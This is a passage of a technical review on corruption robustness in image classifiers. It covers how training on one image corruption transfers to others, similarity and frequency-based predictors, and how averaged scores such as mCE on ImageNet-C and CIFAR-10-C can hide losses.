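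Laugros and colleagues' own results include losses of this kind. They designed two corruptions, a uniform grey border around the image and a grey square covering part of it, that scored 0 with every corruption in ImageNet-C. They then tested four existing ResNet-50s trained to be robust to ImageNet-C. Three did worse than a standard ResNet-50 on both corruptions, by 3 to 9 points of corruption error. The fourth, trained with AugMix, did slightly better on the border and the same on the square. The scores of 0 correctly predicted little benefit, but not that three of the networks would get worse.

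### Testing the score on other networks

A more basic objection to using the overlapping score as a predictor is that computing it for two corruptions requires training and testing on both, which already measures the transfer between them. The score is useful in advance only if it also holds for networks trained in other ways.

The same three researchers tested this in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021). They computed scores for all pairs of 40 corruptions, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the corruptions into six groups with similar lists of scores. Five of the groups are easy to interpret as spatial distortions, blurs, changes in lighting, fine-grained damage and colour changes. The sixth is a mixture whose members overlap much less.

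They then measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet networks, with various architectures and training methods, lost under each corruption. Across the networks, the losses had an average correlation of 0.67 for two corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for two in different groups. The groups came from one small network trained on 100 classes, so this is fairly good evidence that they apply more widely. The correlations show which kinds of robustness tend to occur together, but not how training on one corruption would affect accuracy on another.

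### The minimal sample distance

Mintun and colleagues avoid training a network for every corruption. They start with one network trained on CIFAR-10 with only the usual flips and crops, and use its last hidden layer as a list of features, $\hat f(x)$, for each image $x$. A transformation $t$, such as a particular blur, is represented by the average shift it causes in those features:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

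Two transformations are similar if they shift the features by similar amounts in similar directions. The minimal sample distance (MSD) from a training scheme $p_a$ to a test corruption $p_c$ is

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}}\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\rVert,$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a set of transformations sampled from the training scheme. Mintun and colleagues draw 100,000 of them, find the average shift caused by the test corruption, and keep only the distance to the nearest sample. They average the features over 100 images.

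To test the measure, they took the nine basic image edits used in AugMix, five geometric and four that change colours. Including or leaving out each edit gives 2⁹ = 512 training schemes. They trained a network with each scheme and compared its error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with the scheme's distance to that corruption. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that a closer scheme always had a lower error.

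| Family | Rank correlation between distance and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | impulse 0.90, shot 0.83, Gaussian 0.76 |
| Blur | motion 0.86, defocus 0.83, zoom 0.77, glass 0.69 |
| Weather | fog 0.68, frost 0.66, snow 0.65, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | elastic transformation 0.77, contrast 0.66, pixelation 0.35, JPEG compression 0.33 |

Twelve of the 15 correlations are above 0.6. None of the nine edits is a noise or a blur, so the measure must be detecting less obvious similarities. For example, AugMix sometimes overlays shifted copies of an image, which looks like motion blur. Solarising, which inverts the brighter pixels, can add bright spots, as impulse noise does.

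Variety may explain some of the correlation. A scheme with more edits produces more varied images, so its nearest sample is likely to be closer to any corruption, and varied training tends to reduce errors anyway. A smaller experiment suggests that variety is not the whole explanation. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on one type of edit each and tested them on motion blur. Geometric edits helped considerably, while colour edits did not help at all.

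The measure works poorly for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies too much from image to image for their features to represent it well. The standard model of Yin and colleagues also already does well on brightness, so there is little to predict. But that model makes many more errors on pixelation and JPEG compression, so the low correlations for those two need another explanation.

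The distance fails less broadly for fog. Its correlation with fog error over the 512 schemes is 0.68, but the distance does not predict the error of networks trained with AutoAugment, a set of edits that an algorithm chose to improve accuracy on clean images.

The distance can also be large when transfer is good. One of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar, the test set designed to be unlike ImageNet-C, scatters dark pixels over the image. It looks much like impulse noise, but the measure places it far from it. Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise training reduced the error on this corruption from 68.6% to 35.8%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may have failed here.

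Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the features in each layer by their mean and spread over the training images. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary images, kept its weights fixed, and recomputed only these means and spreads on edited images. Distance still correlated with error, though less strongly than after full training. Part of the benefit of similar training images therefore seems to come from this rescaling. Vision transformers have no batch normalisation, so they would not benefit in the same way.

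### Why a few similar images are enough

Mintun and colleagues chose the nearest sample instead of an average because of an experiment. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noisy images, the error stayed low until the share was almost zero.

The distance between averages would have predicted something quite different. If a share $p$ of the training transformations are impulse noise, with average shift $\mu_n$, and the rest are motion blur, with average shift $\mu_b$, the distance from the training average to impulse noise is

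$$\big\lVert p\,\mu_n + (1-p)\,\mu_b - \mu_n \big\rVert = (1-p)\,\lVert \mu_b - \mu_n\rVert.$$

When 1% of samples have impulse noise, the distance between averages is 99% of what it would be with no noise. The distance to the nearest sample barely changes, because 100,000 samples would still include about 1,000 with impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues also confirmed that the distance between averages is generally a poor predictor of error for the 512 schemes.

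They attribute the low error to networks' ability to memorise rare examples. Even a small share of the training set can contain many such examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a 1% share would provide 500 noisy images in each pass and 50,000 over 100 passes.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers sampled 100,000 AugMix transformations, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small subsets. Training on about 1,000 random transformations worked as well as training on the roughly 5 million that AugMix normally generates. About 100 of the nearest ones did slightly better than all of AugMix. But even always training on the nearest ones improved accuracy by only around 1 point, while training on the most distant ones reduced it by around 5 points. Having some training images similar to the corruptions evidently matters more than having many.

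### Leaving one corruption out of training

If a few similar images are enough, a network trained on many corruptions should do well on a new one that resembles any of them. Yin and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10-C that tests this prediction. For each corruption and severity, they trained a network on all the other corruptions at the same severity, then tested it on the one left out. They excluded motion blur and snow because of software problems, which left 13 corruptions, so each network trained on 12.

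The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Left-out corruption | Standard model | Trained on the others | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 94.5 | 80% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 93.5 | 78% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 90.2 | 78% |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 93.7 | 76% |
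| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 94.1 | 70% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 95.0 | 67% |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 85.0 | 65% |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 | 45% |
| Elastic transformation | 86.0 | 92.2 | 44% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 88.1 | 40% |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 | 6% |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 94.1 | −17% |

Eleven of the 13 scores are above 90%, but they may not show broad robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, because training included a similar corruption in most cases. For example, the network tested on shot noise had trained on speckle and impulse noise, and the one tested on defocus blur had trained on Gaussian, zoom and glass blur. The eight corruptions with the largest shares of errors removed are all noises, blurs or pixelation. These types also overlap the most in Laugros and colleagues' scores.

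The 90.6% accuracy on fog is barely higher than the standard model's, even though the training set included reduced contrast, which resembles fog. The training set also included three kinds of noise, and training on Gaussian noise alone lowers accuracy on fog. Contrast and the other corruptions may have offset a loss caused by the noise.

In Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 experiment, by contrast, each network's accuracy on the noise left out of its training stayed close to chance, even though it had trained on the other noise, which looks very similar.

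The two results are easier to reconcile if corruptions count as related when training on one helps with the other, rather than when they look alike. In the 2018 experiment, training on either noise alone helped little with the other. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise alone helped a great deal with impulse noise, so it is unsurprising that shot and speckle noise also helped. In both experiments, success on the left-out noise depended on whether at least one training corruption already transferred to it. A stricter test would leave out a whole family, such as every blur, but Yin and colleagues did not try this.

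Stimberg and colleagues also trained networks on all but one of their 19 training edits. Accuracy on the omitted edit varied widely, and the networks classified hardly any images correctly when that edit was a grid of icons covering the image. When the researchers added the edits to the training set one by one, accuracy on three other edits kept for testing jumped when a related edit was added and otherwise stayed mostly flat.

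Transfer could be small even when the training and test edits were obviously related. One of the three test edits places the picture into a scene at an angle, for example on the screen of a phone. It combines two of the training edits, a change of perspective and pasting onto a photograph. Training on either one gave only a small improvement on the combination.

### Newer measures

*PRIME* (2021) introduces a training method based on a few simple random image changes. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, the paper measures the distance from a corrupted version to the nearest of 100 randomly edited versions of the same image, using the features of a network trained without labels. The median distance is 0.0064 for unedited images, 0.0026 for AugMix and 0.0016 for PRIME.

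Blur is an exception. AugMix's images look more like blurred images than PRIME's do, and training with AugMix also gives higher accuracy on blur than training with the basic version of PRIME. This is consistent with the idea that similarity drives transfer, but comparing two methods can't show how well similarity predicts transfer in general.

*Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) studies similarity among noises. It trains on random changes of limited size, where the size of a change δ is its p-norm:

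$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is the ordinary distance between two images, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest change to any single value. The special case $p = 0$ counts how many values change, however large the changes are. Training on almost any one type of noise made networks robust to the others, except for the $p = 0$ type. This exception fits the 2018 result because $p = 0$ noise, much like salt-and-pepper noise, changes a limited number of values by any amount. Robustness to corruptions other than pixel noise improved little or got worse.

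*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) measures how much a ResNet-18's features change under each of several transformations after training on one of them. The features changed least under the transformation used in training. The table of results has separate entries for the two directions between each pair of transformations, so it could show one-way transfer that the overlapping score hides by averaging both directions.

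### Similarity compared with spatial frequency

The frequency explanation and the two similarity measures were tested on different questions, so the correlations from the two tests are not directly comparable. Yin and colleagues asked on which corruptions a given network's accuracy would rise or fall, while Mintun and colleagues asked which of 512 training schemes would give the lowest error on a given corruption.

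| | High-frequency share | Overlapping score | Minimal sample distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Clean and corrupted images | A network trained on each corruption | One trained network and sample images |
| Can it differ by direction? | Not for a pair of corruptions | No | Yes, if one corruption is more varied |
| Can it predict a loss? | Yes | No | No |

The minimal sample distance can change when the training and test corruptions are swapped, because it compares the average test corruption with the nearest training sample. Camera-shake kernels vary a lot, so a few may be close to a defocus disk, while disks of various sizes may all be far from the average camera shake. That would match the stronger transfer from camera shake to defocus, though nobody appears to have calculated these distances.

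Feature distance seems to predict transfer to glass blur better than frequency does. Mintun and colleagues found that augmentation with patches of Gaussian noise is close to glass blur in feature space, probably because glass blur shuffles nearby pixels at random. Yin and colleagues found that training with noise raises accuracy by 24 points on glass blur but only 6 on Gaussian blur, and lowers it by 1 point on defocus blur. All three blurs are classed as high-frequency corruptions, so that category alone does not explain the difference.

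Frequency predicts drops in accuracy better than distance does. A large distance between noise and fog suggests that noise training won't help with fog, but it gives no reason to expect an 18-point drop. The frequency explanation predicts a drop because it describes what the network learns to rely on. But its prediction can be badly wrong, as the fog-noise experiment showed.

Mintun and colleagues accept that frequency can affect errors independently of similarity. For example, training on stylised photographs reduces the average error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 52.4%, although the photographs resemble none of its corruptions. They suggest that changing the texture of the training images may help mostly with high-frequency corruptions. A distance between images would not predict this benefit, because it comes from making the network rely less on texture rather than from training it on anything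 like the test corruption.

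## How average scores hide gains and losses

A feature distance or a frequency spectrum can suggest where a network will gain or lose accuracy, but most papers report the actual results as one or two averages. Two standard averages can differ on how much the same network improved. In the CIFAR-10-C results of Yin and colleagues, Gaussian-noise training raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 82.9%, but the mean corruption error (mCE), which averages each corruption's error relative to a reference model's, fell only from 100 to 98.3.

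### Accuracy and mCE for the same noise-trained network

The table gives both networks' error rates in percent, the change in accuracy in percentage points, and the corruption error (CE). Yin and colleagues use the standard model as the reference, so a CE of 100 means no change.

| Corruption | Standard error | Noise-trained error | Change in accuracy | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10.0 | 28.1 | −18.0 | 280 |
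| Contrast | 17.8 | 43.0 | −25.2 | 242 |
| Brightness | 5.1 | 7.6 | −2.5 | 149 |
| Motion blur | 19.2 | 22.9 | −3.6 | 119 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.0 | 15.7 | −1.7 | 112 |
| Defocus blur | 15.4 | 16.3 | −0.9 | 106 |
| Zoom blur | 19.5 | 18.4 | +1.2 | 94 |
| Snow | 15.0 | 11.7 | +3.3 | 78 |
| Gaussian blur | 27.3 | 20.9 | +6.3 | 77 |
| JPEG compression | 19.9 | 9.2 | +10.7 | 46 |
| Glass blur | 43.2 | 19.5 | +23.7 | 45 |
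| Pixelation | 26.8 | 10.2 | +16.7 | 38 |
| Impulse noise | 45.7 | 16.9 | +28.8 | 37 |
| Speckle noise | 29.6 | 8.3 | +21.3 | 28 |
| Shot noise | 32.3 | 7.7 | +24.6 | 24 |
| Average | 22.7 | 17.1 | +5.6 | 98 |

Noise training removed a quarter of all errors, since 17.1/22.7 is about 0.75. The mCE is much higher than 75 because it averages the 15 ratios instead of dividing one average by the other. If accuracy on corruption $k$ falls by $\Delta_k$, the mCE (as a fraction) rises by

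$$\frac{\Delta_k}{K\,\bar{E}_k(f_0)},$$

where $K$ is the number of corruptions and $\bar{E}_k(f_0)$ is the reference model's error on corruption $k$. The smaller that error, the more each lost point costs. The standard model gets only 10.0% of foggy images wrong, so the 18-point loss on fog adds 0.180/(15 × 0.100) = 0.12, or 12 points of mCE. The larger gain on shot noise, 24.6 points, takes off only 5.

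Gains can also change the mCE much less than losses can. A perfect score on one corruption lowers it by at most 100/15, or 6.7 points, while guessing on foggy images, with an error of 90%, would raise it by more than 50 points.

Fog and contrast therefore account for more than a third of the noise-trained network's total. Without them, its mCE over the other 13 corruptions is 73. Leaving out the three noises instead shrinks the gain in average accuracy from 5.6 points to 0.8 and raises the mCE to 115. So on the other 12 corruptions, the network is slightly better by average accuracy but 15% worse by mCE.

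The mCE depends heavily on which model is the reference. With the standard model as the reference, noise training looks like a 2% improvement. With the noise-trained network as the reference, the standard model's mCE is 168, so going without noise training looks 68% worse. A geometric mean, which multiplies the 15 ratios and takes the 15th root, would avoid this inconsistency. It comes to 76 with the first reference and 132 with the second, which agree because 1/0.76 is 1.32. It would still hide the losses on fog and contrast.

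### Other training methods on the same test

Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which trains networks on a much more varied set of image edits. They removed its brightness and contrast edits because CIFAR-10-C includes both as corruptions. The next table compares the AutoAugment network with four of their other networks. Relative mCE subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted images. The values here are calculated from the published accuracies using Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition.

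| Measure | Standard | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 86.1 |
| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | 89 | 64 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 85 | 44 | 64 | 58 |
| Corruptions with lower accuracy | – | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Largest loss (points) | – | 25.2, contrast | 17.3, fog | 13.1, contrast | 2.5, pixelation |

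Adversarial training has better average accuracy than the standard model, a worse mCE, and the best relative mCE of all. The last two differ because the mCE penalises lower clean accuracy again under every corruption, while the relative mCE excludes it. Under brightness, the adversarially trained network has an error of 13.0%, compared with 5.1% for the standard model, which gives a CE of 255. But its error on clean images is already 12.8%, so brightening them adds only 0.2 percentage points. A network that was equally bad on clean and corrupted images would therefore have an excellent relative mCE.

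The noise-trained network and the one with the low-pass filter have nearly the same average accuracy, but their mean corruption errors (mCEs) differ by 9 points. Compared with noise training, the filter lowers accuracy less on fog and contrast, and raises it more on blur and less on noise.

AutoAugment is better than the standard model by all three measures. Accuracy rises from 82.3% to 95.3% on contrast and from 90.0% to 94.6% on fog, and falls only on pixelation. But on shot noise it reaches only 78.3%, compared with 92.3% for the noise-trained network, so noise training is still the better choice when grainy pictures are expected.

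Some of the gain on contrast may also come from training on similar edits. AutoAugment's standard edits include automatic contrast adjustment and equalisation, which spreads out the brightness levels. Yin and colleagues mention removing only the edits named brightness and contrast. They also found some spatial frequencies at which the AutoAugment network was less robust than the standard model, and urge researchers to check their own methods for new weaknesses.

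### ImageNet-C with and without the noise family

The simplest check on ImageNet-C is to leave the noise corruptions out of the average. Rusak and colleagues report the average with and without them for several ResNet-50s. AugMix and training on stylised photographs are the two methods in the table that use no noise. Scores are accuracy in percent.

| Training | All 15 corruptions | 12 corruptions without noise |
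|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Stylised photographs | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Gaussian noise, five values of σ | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Adversarial noise (3 by 3 patterns) and stylised photographs | 52.6 | 50.6 |

Training on noise at σ = 0.5 raises the average score by 10.2 points across all 15 corruptions and by 4.8 across the 12 that aren't noise. The three noise corruptions make up a fifth of the test but contribute more than three-fifths of the total gain. Noise training is a point ahead of AugMix on the full test but more than 3 points behind it on the other 12 corruptions.

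Excluding noise corruptions from the average can turn a gain into a loss. Universal adversarial training raised AlexNet's average accuracy from 21.1% to 22.2%, but with noise excluded, the average fell from 23.9% to 23.1%.

The effect is stronger in Yin and colleagues' ImageNet-C experiment, which covers 12 corruptions applied in memory. Noise training raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 57.4%, but nearly all of the gain was on noise. On the other nine corruptions, the average rose only from 53.5% to 53.7%, because losses of 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast offset gains elsewhere. AutoAugment averaged 58.8% on all 12 corruptions, 1.4 points ahead of noise training, and 58.9% on the nine, 5.2 points ahead.

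On corrupted ImageNet images, the mean corruption error (mCE) relative to the standard model is about 89, better than the 98 on CIFAR-10-C. The standard model already gets 43% of foggy ImageNet images wrong, so a 10-point loss in accuracy raises the corruption error (CE) on fog only to 123. The same kind of tradeoff looks milder on a harder dataset partly because CE divides a model's error by the standard model's error, which is higher there.

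### How related corruptions add weight

An average gives each corruption type an equal share, so a family with more types has more influence. If a test has $K$ types in several groups, with $n_g$ types in group $g$ and average accuracy $\bar{A}_g$ in that group, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{K}\,\bar{A}_g.$$

The benchmark's creators set these weights when they decided how many noises, blurs and kinds of weather to include. CIFAR-10-C as Yin and colleagues used it has three noises and one fog. If it had one noise and three fogs instead, each with the average accuracy change seen for its kind, their noise-trained network would show no gain in average accuracy. On the real benchmark, it gains 5.6 points.

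Laugros and colleagues call a benchmark unbalanced when its overall score is more closely related to robustness on some of its corruptions than on others. To test ImageNet-C for this, they added up each corruption's overlap with the rest, where overlap is how much training on one corruption also helps with another. They split the 15 types into the eight that overlap most (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. The table gives average CE relative to AlexNet for ResNet-50s from earlier work, with the improvement over the standard model in brackets. DeepAugment distorts training images inside an image-to-image network.

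| Training | Eight high-overlap types | Seven other types |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 |
| Stylised photographs | 71 (10) | 68 (5) |
| AugMix | 66 (15) | 65 (8) |
| Adversarial noise (3 by 3 patterns) | 60 (21) | 68 (5) |
| DeepAugment | 59 (22) | 63 (10) |

All four methods help more with the first group than the second. The gap is widest for adversarial noise, which gains 21 points on the first group and 5 on the second. AugMix does better than adversarial noise on the second group but worse on the first. Adversarial noise therefore has the higher average whenever the first group has more than a third of the weight, and in ImageNet-C that group has 8/15, or 53%.

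Laugros and colleagues argue that robustness to several kinds of blur is no more valuable than robustness to changes in lighting. They suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it does not overlap with any already there. This would stop one family of corruptions from dominating the score, but it would not match the weights to a particular use. A camera used mostly at night produces noisy images far more often than foggy ones, so a test with several types of noise may be reasonable for it.

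A benchmark can also miss a weakness entirely. The adversarial-noise network's CE is 5 points worse than the standard model's on Laugros and colleagues' border corruption and 8 points worse on their square corruption, and neither corruption overlaps with any in ImageNet-C.

Adding these two corruption types to the benchmark would hardly reveal the problem. The network's advantage in mCE is about 13.5 points over the original 15 types and would still be about 11 over all 17. A reader would have to look at the scores for the two added types separately.

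### Testing on unlike corruptions

Mintun and colleagues tested how much of the improvement on ImageNet-C carries over to dissimilar corruptions. They built 30 new corruptions, from colour distortions to warps, and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space they used to measure distance. They chose severities so that the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, would be about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with ordinary training. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any robust training method performed, so they could not have picked corruptions to put a particular method at a disadvantage.

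The table gives error in percent for ResNet-50s, and the last two columns show how far each error is below the baseline. Other groups trained the adversarial-noise and DeepAugment networks with somewhat different settings, so small differences between them and the other networks mean little.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
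| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Noise patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Noise patches and AugMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over the baseline, while noise patches keep about an eighth. Every method does worse on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, but all still beat the baseline.

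The augmentation methods' poorer results on ImageNet-C-bar are more likely due to the dissimilarity of its corruptions than to the set being harder for good networks in general. Mintun and colleagues checked this by testing five networks that owe their robustness mainly to architecture or extra data. Three had lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, one had nearly the same error, and one had error about a point higher.

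But the ImageNet-C-bar average has the same weakness as other averages. One of its ten corruptions, scattered dark pixels that resemble impulse noise, accounts for about three-quarters of the gain from training with noise patches and about 86% of the gain from training with adversarial noise. The average also hides the fact that training with adversarial noise raises the error on a checkerboard pattern of hidden squares from 49.4% to 56.9%.

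The CIFAR-10 version of the test is an even clearer case. Noise patches lower the average error from 27.1% to 23.8%, but all of that improvement comes from the scattered dark pixels, where error falls from 42.9% to 9.0%. The average error over the other nine corruptions is about the same as the baseline's, and error on one of them, colour fringing like that from a poor lens, rises from 42.9% to 59.5%.

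Mintun and colleagues conclude that one benchmark and one aggregate score are probably not enough. They compare the corruption types to a dataset of only 15 examples, on which researchers both develop and test their methods. They recommend keeping some corruptions back for a final test, as people ordinarily do with examples in machine learning.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers vary in how much they show beyond an average score. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as average accuracy over 19 corruptions and five severities, and compares training methods by that number. *LCA* (2026), which is about learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, uses the same kind of average, then averages the result with a score from a second benchmark of small perturbations. But it also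 plots accuracy for each corruption type, so readers can check for losses.

In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) report separate averages for the standard corruptions and the C-bar set. On CIFAR-10, they compared a network trained with random erasing, which blanks out part of each image, with one that also trained on patches of noise, excluding any noise types in the tests. Adding the noise raised accuracy by 12 points on the standard corruptions, from 72.9% to 85.0%, but by only 3 on the C-bar set, from 78.4% to 81.4%. Reporting only the first average would have made the gain look four times as large as it was on the C-bar set.

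*Suppress and Diversify* reports the mCE on each of four test sets and the average of the four. Its method improves the average for all 28 combinations of network and training recipe in its main and extended tables, but worsens the mCE on ImageNet-C-bar for ten of them. For example, the ImageNet-C-bar mCE of a network trained with AugMix rises from 74.8 to 75.4, while its average falls from 74.4 to 71.9. Two of the four test sets apply the same 15 corruption types, one to the usual ImageNet photographs and the other to a newer collection, so those types count twice in the average.

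Other papers draw more cautious conclusions from averages. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) lists errors for each CIFAR-10-C corruption and warns against drawing a single conclusion about robustness from them. However, its plot comparing the method with other models covers only five corruptions, four of which are noises or blurs.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark of 49 corruptions for models that take both images and text, ranks models by mCE but uses each model's worst drop and rate of severe failures to assess the risk of deploying it. Ranking the models by how much they lose relative to what they gain from seeing the image gives a different order than ranking them by mCE. Outside image classification, *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) also reports the error in the worst scenario separately, because mCE depends on the reference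 model and does not identify the worst case.

### The case for a single average

A single average is the right summary under one fairly natural assumption. If corruption $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the images a network will meet, its accuracy in use is

$$\sum_k p_k A_k.$$

When the share of each corruption is unknown, a simple choice is to give them all equal shares, which makes the sum equal to average accuracy. Under that assumption, Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network is better than the standard model, because its gains on noise outweigh its losses on fog and contrast.

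However, the assumption leaves out clean images. In that experiment, noise training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raised average corrupted accuracy by 5.6 points. If a fraction $q$ of images are corrupted, the expected change in accuracy is $5.6q - 2.6(1-q)$, which is positive only when $q$ is above about 32%. If one in ten of a system's images were corrupted, the standard model would be more accurate overall, even if the corruptions occurred in the same proportions as in the benchmark.

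Averages are also useful during development. Rusak and colleagues trained networks with many values of σ and needed a way to choose one, which a table of 15 separate scores per network does not provide. Committing to an average in advance also makes it harder to pick out whichever score supports a preferred conclusion.

The average score should also be less affected by chance than the score on a single corruption, though it can still vary a lot between runs. Siedel and colleagues trained each network five times in their experiments with label smoothing. The standard deviation of the 19-corruption average was 0.2 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 to 2.1 points on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. A difference of a point or two on a single corruption, from a single run, deserves even less trust than a difference of that size in the average.

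When the application is known, it may be better to change which corruptions are averaged. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) selects corruptions for each application area before computing an mCE. This gives engineers a single number with more sensible weights, but it depends on someone correctly guessing which corruptions the system will encounter.

### Reading a robustness table

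*Suppress and Diversify* reports that its method lowers the mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 66.5 to 61.5 for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe. The method keeps first-layer filters whose output changes little between a clean image and an altered copy.

The corruption error (CE) falls on 12 of the 15 corruptions. The biggest change is on pixelation, where the CE falls from 80.7 to 54.7, followed by the three noise corruptions, where it falls by about 11 points each.

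The altered copies used to select filters have changed contrast and added noise, so the noise corruptions are not really new. Excluding these corruptions from the mean reduces the improvement in mCE from 5.0 points to 3.5, and excluding pixelation as well reduces it to 1.4.

The largest loss is on brightness, where the CE rises by 3.8 points. It also rises by 3.7 points on fog and 2.4 on snow. Accuracy on clean images falls from 80.7% to 79.5%, which may explain part of these losses.

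These CEs are relative to AlexNet's error rates, so the losses amount to about 3 percentage points of accuracy on fog and 2 on brightness. The same losses would look larger if the CEs were relative to the standard ResNet-50, whose errors on both corruptions are much lower.

On ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions are dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, the mCE falls by 1.1 points, from 66.1 to 65.0. This is less than a quarter of the improvement on ImageNet-C.
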